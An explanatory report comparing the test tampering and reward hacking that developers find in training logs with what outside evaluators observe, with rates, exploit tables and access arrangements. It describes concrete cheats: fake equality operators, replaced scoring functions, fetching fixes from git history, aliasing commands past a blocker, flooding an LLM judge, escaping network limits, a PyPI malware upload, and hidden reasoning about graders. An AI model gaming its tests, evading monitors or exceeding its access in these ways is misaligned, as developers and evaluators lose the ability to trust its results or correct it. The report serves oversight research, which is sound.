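# Comparing test tampering in AI training logs with what outside evaluators observe

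## Test tampering, and who can see which records

AI agents that write and run code sometimes cheat by test tampering, which means altering, bypassing or reading the tests, scoring code or task environment so that unfinished work appears finished. For example, an agent may edit the tests its work has to pass or replace the program that computes its score. Developers and outside evaluators see and publish different information about this behavior. Developers can find it in the logs they keep while training a model, while outside evaluators mostly find it later, when they test a finished or nearly finished model.

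*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes a simple case from 2025 involving OpenAI's o3. The task used PyTorch, a software library for calculating with large arrays of numbers, and METR's scoring code compared o3's output with the correct answer. PyTorch lets programmers define their own kinds of array and decide how operations work on them. Instead of doing the calculation, o3 returned a dummy array with its own equality operator, which made the scorer's comparison, `a == b`, come out true whatever the correct answer was. The dummy had the right shape and data type, so it passed the preliminary checks, and it took about 0 milliseconds to run. Judged by its score alone, this looks like a correct and very fast program. An evaluator would have to read the code, or o3's own frank description of it, to discover the tampering.

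### How training reinforces a cheat

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to a good score. Training a model to code this way requires many tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba describes how it makes them. The team starts with a change that programmers made to a public project to fix a reported problem. It separates the fix from its accompanying tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and packs everything into an isolated container with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team accepts the script only if it returns fail for the broken code and pass for the repaired code. A task, its tools and its grader (the program or model that scores an attempt) together make up an RL environment.

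Training then repeats one loop a great many times:

1. The model receives the task and works on it, reading files, running commands and editing code.
2. The grader runs the tests on whatever the model left behind.
3. The result becomes a number, the reward: usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the steps taken in well-rewarded attempts become more likely, and those in badly rewarded attempts less likely.

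A successful cheat persists because the fourth step reinforces it as strongly as a real fix that earns the same reward. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Leaving aside a scaling factor, it strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to the difference. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, and out of eight attempts one fixes the bug, one cheats by replacing the equality operator, and six fail, the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The real fix and the cheat are each 0.75 above the average, and each failure is 0.25 below it. If the task is too hard and only the cheat passes, the average drops to 0.125, the cheat is 0.875 above it, and there is no honest solution to reinforce. That fits a remark in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) that shortcuts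 emerge earliest on the hardest problems.

The algorithm doesn't take into account how an attempt passed, and normally the tests don't either, because, as the Qwen Team points out, they check only the final state of the code. A cheat is therefore rewarded only if the attempt passes. In one set of Qwen's training attempts, from environments the team had already hardened, 41% of attempts that tampered with the scoring machinery passed, compared with 60% of all attempts and 72% of those that fetched a ready-made solution. In that set, at least, the reward favoured fetching a solution over tampering with the scoring.

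Wrong work also earns rewards when nobody has touched the tests, because the tests are too weak to catch it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 attempts from the published training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes, and a second AI reviewer's verdicts gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No human labelled the cases. One wrong fix recognised the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. The agent's developers trained it to imitate passing attempts instead of running the full RL loop, but the tests still determined which attempts it learned from.

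### Why cheating in an evaluation means something different

In an evaluation, the evaluator sets a task, the agent attempts it, and a grader scores it, as in the first three steps of the loop. The fourth step is missing, because the score goes into a report and the model isn't updated. METR points out in the first footnote of its post that the models it tests receive no reward for their scores, so cheating is evidence that a model learned to cheat in training, in environments presumably similar to METR's, and carried the habit over.

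METR's most suggestive example comes from a task built on programming-contest problems. Agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere in the environment and wrote code to read them, although no answers were there. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something training had instilled.

Still, cheating in an evaluation doesn't prove that a model learned the cheat in training. A capable model might work out a shortcut on the spot, especially if it can see the scoring code. METR thought that being able to see the scoring function on some tasks might have given o3 the idea, and o3 cheated far more often on those tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) words this more carefully, writing only that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training. An evaluation record alone can't show where a particular cheat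 came from. Someone would have to look for the same cheat in the training logs, which most people who find cheats in evaluations have never had.

### What people count, and where they look

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Test tampering is one form of it. An agent that searches the web for the published fix is also reward hacking, but it does not change the tests or the environment.

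An exploit type is a named way of cheating, such as reading hidden tests or replacing the scoring function, and it is the natural unit for checking whether cheating in training and cheating in evaluation overlap. However, sources define these types differently. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses two broad categories. "Solution contamination" means that a model obtained the answer, for instance from a newer version of the code on GitHub. "Grader gaming" means that it exploited a gap in the scoring, for instance by commenting out the checks inside a test. The Qwen Team sorts its training attempts into seven categories, with separate ones for tampering with the tests' expected answers and tampering with the machinery that runs the tests. Both would presumably count as grader gaming under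 CAISI's scheme, so two lists of exploits can match under CAISI's categories but differ under Qwen's.

The basic record is the transcript, the full account of one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, describes it as a log of the agent's activity that begins with the task instruction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that the transcript should also include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. The o3 case supports this, because a transcript with the final score but no record of the comparison would show a pass without the reason for it. A training log is the developer's collection of transcripts, scores and decisions from a whole training run.

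Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is valuable because a plan to cheat often appears there before the model acts on it. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in training. Checkpoints matter because a model finds some weaknesses in an environment only once it is good enough, so early and late checkpoints may cheat in different ways.

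Nobody can read all of this by hand, so developers and evaluators use monitors, which are models or programs that read transcripts and flag suspected cheating. (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls them scanners.) They vary a good deal:

- METR's monitor for some of its o3 runs was another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short instruction to look for cheating. METR called it crude.
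- Qwen's works during training. It checks commands, network accesses and edited files against a list of suspicious patterns, and the team adds to the list as new tricks turn up.
- CAISI gives its reviewer models a list of known cheats for each benchmark, plus an "other" category, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

When no monitor flags a cheat, usually nobody reads the transcript, not even the company that holds it. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. The search found four cases, including one from January that was not discovered until August.

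The public learns about most of this from the system card, a report on a model's tests and behaviour. The developer publishes it with the model and decides what it includes.

### Who can read which record

People often say that developers see training and evaluators see only deployed behaviour, which was and still is roughly true for most outsiders. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo is itself an evaluator and was arguing for more access.

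OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reported giving assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Raw reasoning was harder to get. METR wrote a classifier to check o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent back the 15 that scored highest and 10 drawn at random from the rest.

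Outside evaluators gained wider access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

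The OpenAI pilots give evaluators varying access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plans to let METR sample checkpoints and training attempts from OpenAI's largest RL run and to give Apollo selected checkpoints and relevant training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions access to a large number of past training and evaluation transcripts, starting in early December. None of this amounts to the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported and Transluce acknowledges.

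The table is current as of early December 2026. A contracted evaluator tests a model by arrangement with the developer, usually from outside the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with its internal records.

| Record | Developer | Contracted evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | All that it stored | Normally none | Samples or selected sets | Published excerpts; full sets for a few open models |
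| Grader code used in training | Yes | Normally none, only its own graders | Some, depending on the assessment | Open environments only |
| Intermediate checkpoints | All that it saved | Sometimes, before release | Selected ones | None for most closed models |
| Raw reasoning | Yes | Sometimes, more often since 2026 | Yes, for at least some models | Mostly hidden or summarised for closed models |
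| Final model | Yes | Yes, often shortly before release | Yes, and some internal-only models | After release |
| User sessions | Yes, within its privacy rules | Normally none | Some evidence from use inside the company | Each user's own |

User sessions can become training records, even though they seem to be the clearest examples of deployed behaviour. The Qwen Team, for example, built a training set of 125,528 transcripts from senior engineers at its own company using a coding assistant in their everyday work. Public access to grader code is better than one might expect, because anyone can download an open environment and attack its tests, as Rajan did. Such attacks show which cheats would pass the tests, but not which ones a company's model found during training.

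The embedded column also describes what evaluators may read, which is more than they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early product of the new access and did not study cheating. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had already said in its announcement that it could not share training information publicly because it is commercially sensitive.

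Anyone outside these arrangements can compare two published lists, one of the exploit types that a developer chose to report from training and one of those that an outside evaluator noticed and was free to report. A match or mismatch between the lists can have several explanations. If only the evaluator's list includes replacing the equality operator, the trick may never have come up in training, it may have appeared in a transcript that nobody opened, or the developer may have seen it and left it out of the system card. If both lists include it, the model may have carried the behavior from one setting to the other, or both sides may have searched for the same well-known trick.

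## What developers report from their training runs

Developers describe exploit types across several kinds of document, so readers have to assemble a list themselves. Anthropic includes a review of training transcripts in its system cards and has added more in later posts about safety failures. The Qwen Team and other developers of open models describe particular cheats in technical reports, mostly to explain how they stopped them. Some of these accounts only name the cheat, while others give rates that are hard to compare because developers count different things.

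### Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, describes how the company reviewed behaviour during RL. Anthropic sampled "several hundred thousand" transcripts from across much of the training process. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each transcript in stages, condensing its own summaries, and then judged how surprising or concerning the result was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training.

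The model sometimes got around its training environment's network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task, which Anthropic considered the most notable finding. It tried this in about 0.05% of all training episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task) and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, the monitor flagged the model for giving itself more access than the task allowed when something blocked it. For example, the model opened a command line from a restricted graphical interface, or recovered information that the task had deliberately hidden. It sometimes did such things even when told not to.

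Anthropic gives no exact sample size, so the percentages can't be converted into exact counts. In a sample of 300,000, they would correspond to about 150 attempts to reach the internet, 30 successes and 600 flags for extra access. A bigger problem is that the rates cover "all training episodes", including tasks where internet access would not have helped. If it could have helped in only one episode in fifty, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 2.5% in those episodes. Anthropic writes that the behaviour was rare even where it could have been viable and helpful, but gives no rate for those settings. It also doesn't break the figures down by stage of training, so a cheat that emerged late and spread would look the same as one that stayed at a low level throughout.

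Anthropic mentions test tampering only briefly, listing the deletion of failing tests, instead of fixing the underlying problem, among behaviours consistent with earlier models. It gives no rate. The method may also have missed cases, because a summary can easily omit a one-line change to a test, and a reader model used to find surprising behaviour may not flag a cheat that every recent model has used.

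The same card does compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and Mythos Preview cheated the least. But Anthropic built those tasks separately from its training environments, so the result is evidence about the finished model and not about what happened during training.

Almost five months later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed an episode that the card's section on training doesn't mention, from the same training run. In February, Anthropic had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had learned this in environments whose instructions did mention one. It was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the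 environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits. A cheat that is absent from the finished model and its system card may therefore have arisen during training and been removed.

The August post also counts flawed environments, as opposed to episodes. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in that time, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The post doesn't report how many of these rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a fraction of runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

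Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, covers one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic again sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, and used Claude Opus 4.7 as well as Opus 4.6 to read them. It described the cheats more precisely this time. The model recovered reference solutions from a project's version history or build caches, decided what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and presented answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic gave no rates for any of these. Evading the network, which came first in the April findings, isn't on the June list, and a reader can't tell whether it had stopped, become rarer or been left out.

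The main finding in June was that the model's reasoning became illegible during long attempts in a few environments, most severely in a card puzzle. The reasoning turned into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, which give a monitor that relies on the chain of thought little usable information.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The model wrote that the section was fair, but that it covers the released version and doesn't recount every problem Anthropic found and fixed during development. Anthropic called this review broadly reasonable but somewhat warmer in tone than seemed merited.

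Training reviews have since become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, including the one for Claude Sonnet 5. The review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has separate parts on grader awareness that the model puts into words, on computer-use environments, and on reward hacking and lying in RL environments.

### Reasoning about the grader

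A model can also reason about how a grader will score it without writing that reasoning down. Researchers look for such reasoning with white-box methods, which analyse the model's internal activity instead of its text. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was reasoning about its grader, in one case about how to disguise certain actions so the grader wouldn't notice them. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the monitor that summarised the transcripts couldn't have found it there.

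Anthropic measured this in more detail for Mythos 5. The model occasionally reasoned about being graded, or about satisfying a grader in ways that went against the user's intent. It did so somewhat more than Opus 4.8 and almost never put this reasoning into words. The reasoning was disproportionately common in training environments with exploitable graders, increased during training, and was less common in deployment settings. In its summary of the card, the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a figure of about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, and describes 6% as actively exploitative.

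These percentages are far higher than any rate in the training reviews, but they measure how often the model thinks about a grader, which isn't cheating. The effect Anthropic gives as an example is a change in presentation, with the model putting more emphasis on how it was complying with instructions. Anthropic saw no significant effect on higher-stakes behaviour. The difference between settings matters more for comparing training with evaluation, because a habit that depends on sensing a grader should appear in training and in evaluations that resemble training, and less often in ordinary use.

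Citing a 2025 OpenAI paper, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that using a monitor to read a model's reasoning helps detect reward hacking. It also reports that making the monitor part of the reward can lead the model to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

Rogero also describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then tested how it responded when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. This agrees with Anthropic's finding for Mythos 5, which came from looking inside the model, though neither result measures how often the models cheated.

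### Cheating through a project's history

Developers of open models have mostly reported agents cheating by looking up the fix in the project's history. A coding task made from a real project comes with a repository, which contains the project's files and a record of past changes kept by a tool called git. Restoring the files to their state before the fix doesn't necessarily remove the fix from the record, so an agent may find it by running `git log --all`. The standard protection is to delete the repository's remotes (its links to online copies), branches and tags before training.

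According to Qwen's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), disconnecting the repository from GitHub was enough only for a while. In later stages of RL, agents tried to reconnect it with `git remote add`, or to fetch the history again with `git clone` or `curl`. Qwen couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git` or `curl`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

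Qwen plotted performance on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes, throughout training with and without this blocker. With the blocker, the agent's average number of turns rose from 50 to 130, which Qwen interpreted as an emerging ability to handle long tasks. Without it, the agent learned to extract the answer with various git commands as it became more capable.

The plots are valuable because they follow a training run over time, which most published accounts don't. However, they show performance rather than an exploit rate, and Qwen doesn't separate genuine fixes from copied ones in the score without the blocker. The evidence that the blocker worked is a manual inspection, after which Qwen wrote that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". Qwen doesn't state how large the inspection was.

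Keyword rules are also easy to evade. Anthropic reports that during internal use, Mythos 5 got past a block on commands such as git by defining `G="git"` and using `G` in later commands.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) plots how often phrases such as `git log --all` appeared in transcripts over the course of an experimental RL run. The run used Qwen3-32B rather than MiMo, in environments that still contained the later changes. A phrase count includes harmless commands and misses any wording that isn't on the list. For MiMo, the team cleaned the environments and says it repeatedly confirmed that there was no reward hacking, but it doesn't explain how.

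*Maco-RL* (2026) describes this kind of cheating in two sets of training tasks and on two evaluation benchmarks. In early experiments, agents looked up fixes in the git history or copied finished code already in the environment. In one training task, the agent copied an implementation from a folder of build files. On the benchmark FeatureBench, it recovered the target code from a parallel source folder and then dealt with the resulting import errors.

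Outsiders would like to measure this kind of overlap, but *Maco-RL* gives no counts. The match may also be due more to the environments than to the model. Agents could access the answer in both sets of environments, so an agent could have discovered the cheat separately in each.

### Rates for each type of cheat

*The Verification Horizon* gives the fullest breakdown by exploit type, based on Qwen's automated review of training attempts by a model called Qwen-Turbo. The model most often fitted its solution to visible tests (30% of attempts) or searched the repository's history (21%). It made changes with the evaluator in mind in about 8.8% of attempts, looked up the fix outside the environment in 7.0%, and retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3%. It tampered with the scoring system in 8.3% and with the tests' expected answers in 3.7%.

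Qwen calls these categories "hacking-susceptible behaviors", and the percentages aren't quite rates of cheating because some of the attempts were probably innocent. For example, human programmers also read a repository's history, and an agent that did so would rarely have found the fix because Qwen had already removed later changes. One attempt may also fall into several categories, so adding up the percentages could overstate the total. The breakdown doesn't include the number of attempts or the stage of training.

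Qwen then trained the model with a monitor that lowered the reward for suspicious attempts. To keep the monitor up to date, a reviewer model periodically read recent transcripts, focusing on attempts that had passed the tests or set off the monitor.

Qwen's results for the monitor come from three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, so they describe evaluation rather than training:

| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
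|---|---|---|
| Set off the monitor, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and set off the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without setting it off | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes (sum of the two rows above) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model that cheated more had the higher overall pass rate, so anyone who saw only that figure would have preferred it. The comparison favours the monitored model in one respect, because the same monitor was used both to train it and to identify cheating. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor didn't detect, passes obtained that way would count as legitimate.

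Language model graders allow other cheats. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Meta, has a verifier that uses a language model to judge part of each attempt. When the team used this verifier as the reward in RL experiments, an agent working on search tasks learned to submit strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted attempts that should have failed. The team added a style check, which stopped the cheat in later experiments, but did not report how often it had occurred.

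### Searching for the causes of four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

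The assessment is useful here because Anthropic started from behaviour in an evaluation and searched its training records for the origin. However, the behaviour was breaking into outside systems, which isn't test tampering.

Anthropic used a classifier to search training transcripts for milder cases, in which the model recognised a constraint and then justified working around it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in RL, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. For Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.1%, and for three other models it stayed between 2.4% and 2.9%.

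Anthropic then sorted Mythos 5's flagged episodes by the kind of excuse. The largest group, 42.1%, was labeled "The tests won't check this". In one example, the model decided that quitting and restarting a program was technically a violation, but reasoned that the final state of a file would be graded. If the same share held late in training, this excuse appeared in about 0.8% of all episodes. In another 15.5% of flagged episodes, the model guessed at the answer key. In one case, it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably had 6.

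Excuses based on being in a simulation, as in the PyPI incident, were rare. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and justified it this way. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, some of which were impossible because of flaws in the environment. In the related task families, the rate was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. The early rate is 26 times the overall one, so an average over all episodes can greatly understate how common the behaviour is in particular tasks.

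Anthropic found no single root cause. It argued that its environments don't directly incentivise biased reasoning, because the rates didn't rise during training. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence against reinforcement than a rise would have been for it, since other parts of training may have been reducing the behaviour at the same time.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that training with more alignment environments can reduce biased reasoning. Starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL, Anthropic trained a second version with more of these environments. In one kind, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic ran the models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and a grader model scored their biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average was 5.2 at the shared checkpoint, 4.1 for the released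 Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the second version.

Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers that omission a mistake. Searching the training transcripts for cheats wouldn't have revealed this cause, because it was something missing from the training.

The assessment also gives a reason to be cautious about low rates. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The models that summarise training transcripts could make the same error.

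Developers can sometimes trace a habit to its source more easily. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation for why several of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" persona had given higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. A word like "goblin" is far easier to search for than a style of reasoning. Developers can also miss a behaviour for some time. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it.

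### The reports on five points

The table compares the main exploit, or group of exploits, in each account.

| Account | Exploit named | Rate | Denominator | Checkpoint | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Evading network limits to download data | 0.05% tried, 0.01% succeeded | All training episodes | Much of the run, combined | None in the training review |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Solutions from version history or build caches | None | None; several hundred thousand transcripts sampled | Much of the run, combined | None in the training review |
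| Anthropic, August post | Notes to a reviewer, piled-up disclaimers | None | None | February 2026 | Discarded three days of training, changed environments |
| Anthropic, September assessment | Arguing around a constraint | 1.7% to 3.4% for Mythos 5 | All training episodes | Early, middle and late | Fixed or removed environments, more alignment training |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Fetching repository history again | None | None | Later RL; performance plotted by step | Command blocker |
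| *The Verification Horizon* | Seven types, two of them tampering | 3.7% to 30% | Training attempts, number not given | Not given | Monitor that lowers rewards |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Looking up later changes in git | Phrase counts | Transcripts of a different model | Plotted over training | Cleaned environments |
| *Gaia2* | Overwhelming a judge with code | None | None | Not given | Style check |
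| *Maco-RL* | Copying from git history or leftover code | None | None | Early experiments | Removed leaked code, protected test files |

The most common exploit, reported in five of the nine accounts, is searching a project's history. CAISI's term for this is solution contamination. Its frequency may reflect how many training tasks come from public repositories as much as how models behave. Only *The Verification Horizon* gives separate rates for changing the tests or the scoring system, so there are few published training figures to compare with evaluators' reports of grader gaming.

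The rates can't be used to rank the companies because they cover different behaviors and different sets of tasks. Qwen's 21% covers any search of a repository's history in coding tasks, successful or not, while Anthropic's 0.05% covers one drastic act, evading the network, across all its training tasks.

The accounts that follow a behaviour over time also report different trends. Qwen's agents found new ways to access the history as they improved, while biased reasoning in Anthropic's models stayed level or fell. Rewards may explain the difference, since a copied fix usually earns one, while an excuse for breaking a rule may not.

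Developers' remedies change the later training logs, which makes them harder to compare with evaluations. After Qwen blocked the routes to GitHub, its training transcripts no longer showed agents getting fixes that way. But blocking a command doesn't necessarily train a model to stop trying it, so an evaluator whose environment has no such block might still see the model fetch a fix from GitHub, even though the later training logs show no successful attempts.

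## What outside evaluators see

Outside evaluators first found cheating while measuring models' capabilities. Successful cheating inflates an agent's score, so evaluators began reading transcripts to protect their results. Many of their published figures still come from capability tests, although some groups have since built benchmarks and audits specifically to detect cheating.

### o3 on METR's tasks

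METR's 2025 study of o3 is old, but few later evaluations give such clear numbers. METR ran o3 on two sets of tasks before OpenAI released the model. HCAST contains software tasks with scores capped at 1, and on many of them the agent either passes or fails. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, where a better solution earns a higher score. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs or more, and o3 cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

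One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer, and o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it. The code also turned off a synchronisation step that the scorer needed to time the work. On a task involving programming contests, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success. After o3 planned the first of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

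METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs by hand, which revealed cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and received ordinary scores. On HCAST, a successful cheat gets the same score as honest work, so METR used its Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitor to check the transcripts. The monitor flagged suspicious steps and estimated the likelihood that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both methods raised many false alarms, and staff checked the flagged runs. Each method also missed cases that the other caught, so the published rates are probably too low.

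Some of the 43-fold gap could come from closer reading, since METR read every run in some RE-Bench families but only the flagged runs on HCAST. METR's main suggested explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but it also mentions that the tasks may have been harder and that the agent software was different.

The percentages come from an earlier version of o3, and METR saw similar results on the released version. Results from two versions can't show when o3 learned to cheat or whether any training environment rewarded these tricks.

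### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A year later, in June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable measurement. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

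METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it doesn't give the rate. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are test tampering because Sol accessed material that was part of the scoring.

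The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them (three out of six), and 70% if they count as successes. This choice also changes the time horizon a lot, because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

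Each treatment is a guess about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the cheats as failures assumes it would never have solved those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Discarding them assumes the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat when stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

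For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", and access to the raw chain of thought. Their agreement let OpenAI review and approve METR's post. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own use of the model. This was much more than METR had for o3, but it didn't include earlier checkpoints or the graders used in training. METR could therefore describe Sol's cheating in detail but couldn't trace its source.

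METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because if OpenAI can detect and report overt cheating, it would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection, and a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule this out. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate in outside tests could mean that training has removed the habit or that the cheats have become harder to spot.

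In September, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR explicitly did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, so the evaluation can't show whether Opus 5.5 cheats less than Sol.

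Outside evaluators also do not always test the version that the developer releases. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested a snapshot that it labelled "Model 3 Early" in a later report.

### Successful and failed cheats in government tests

CAISI searched old transcripts that it had collected for other purposes. Three reviewer models scored each transcript, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every successful cheat. Hamin and Edelman give the resulting rates, which they describe as lower bounds:

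| Benchmark | What the agent should do | Cheat that worked | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string (a "flag") by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
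| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Attack a server through a given vulnerability | Crashed the server some other way | 4.8% |

These figures are averages over several models, which differed widely. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks, for 2,490 attempts in all. The 0.1% is two attempts, both by o3. The 0.2% is the five attempts reviewers found, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which therefore cheated this way on 1% of its tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three successful lookups and o3 for one.

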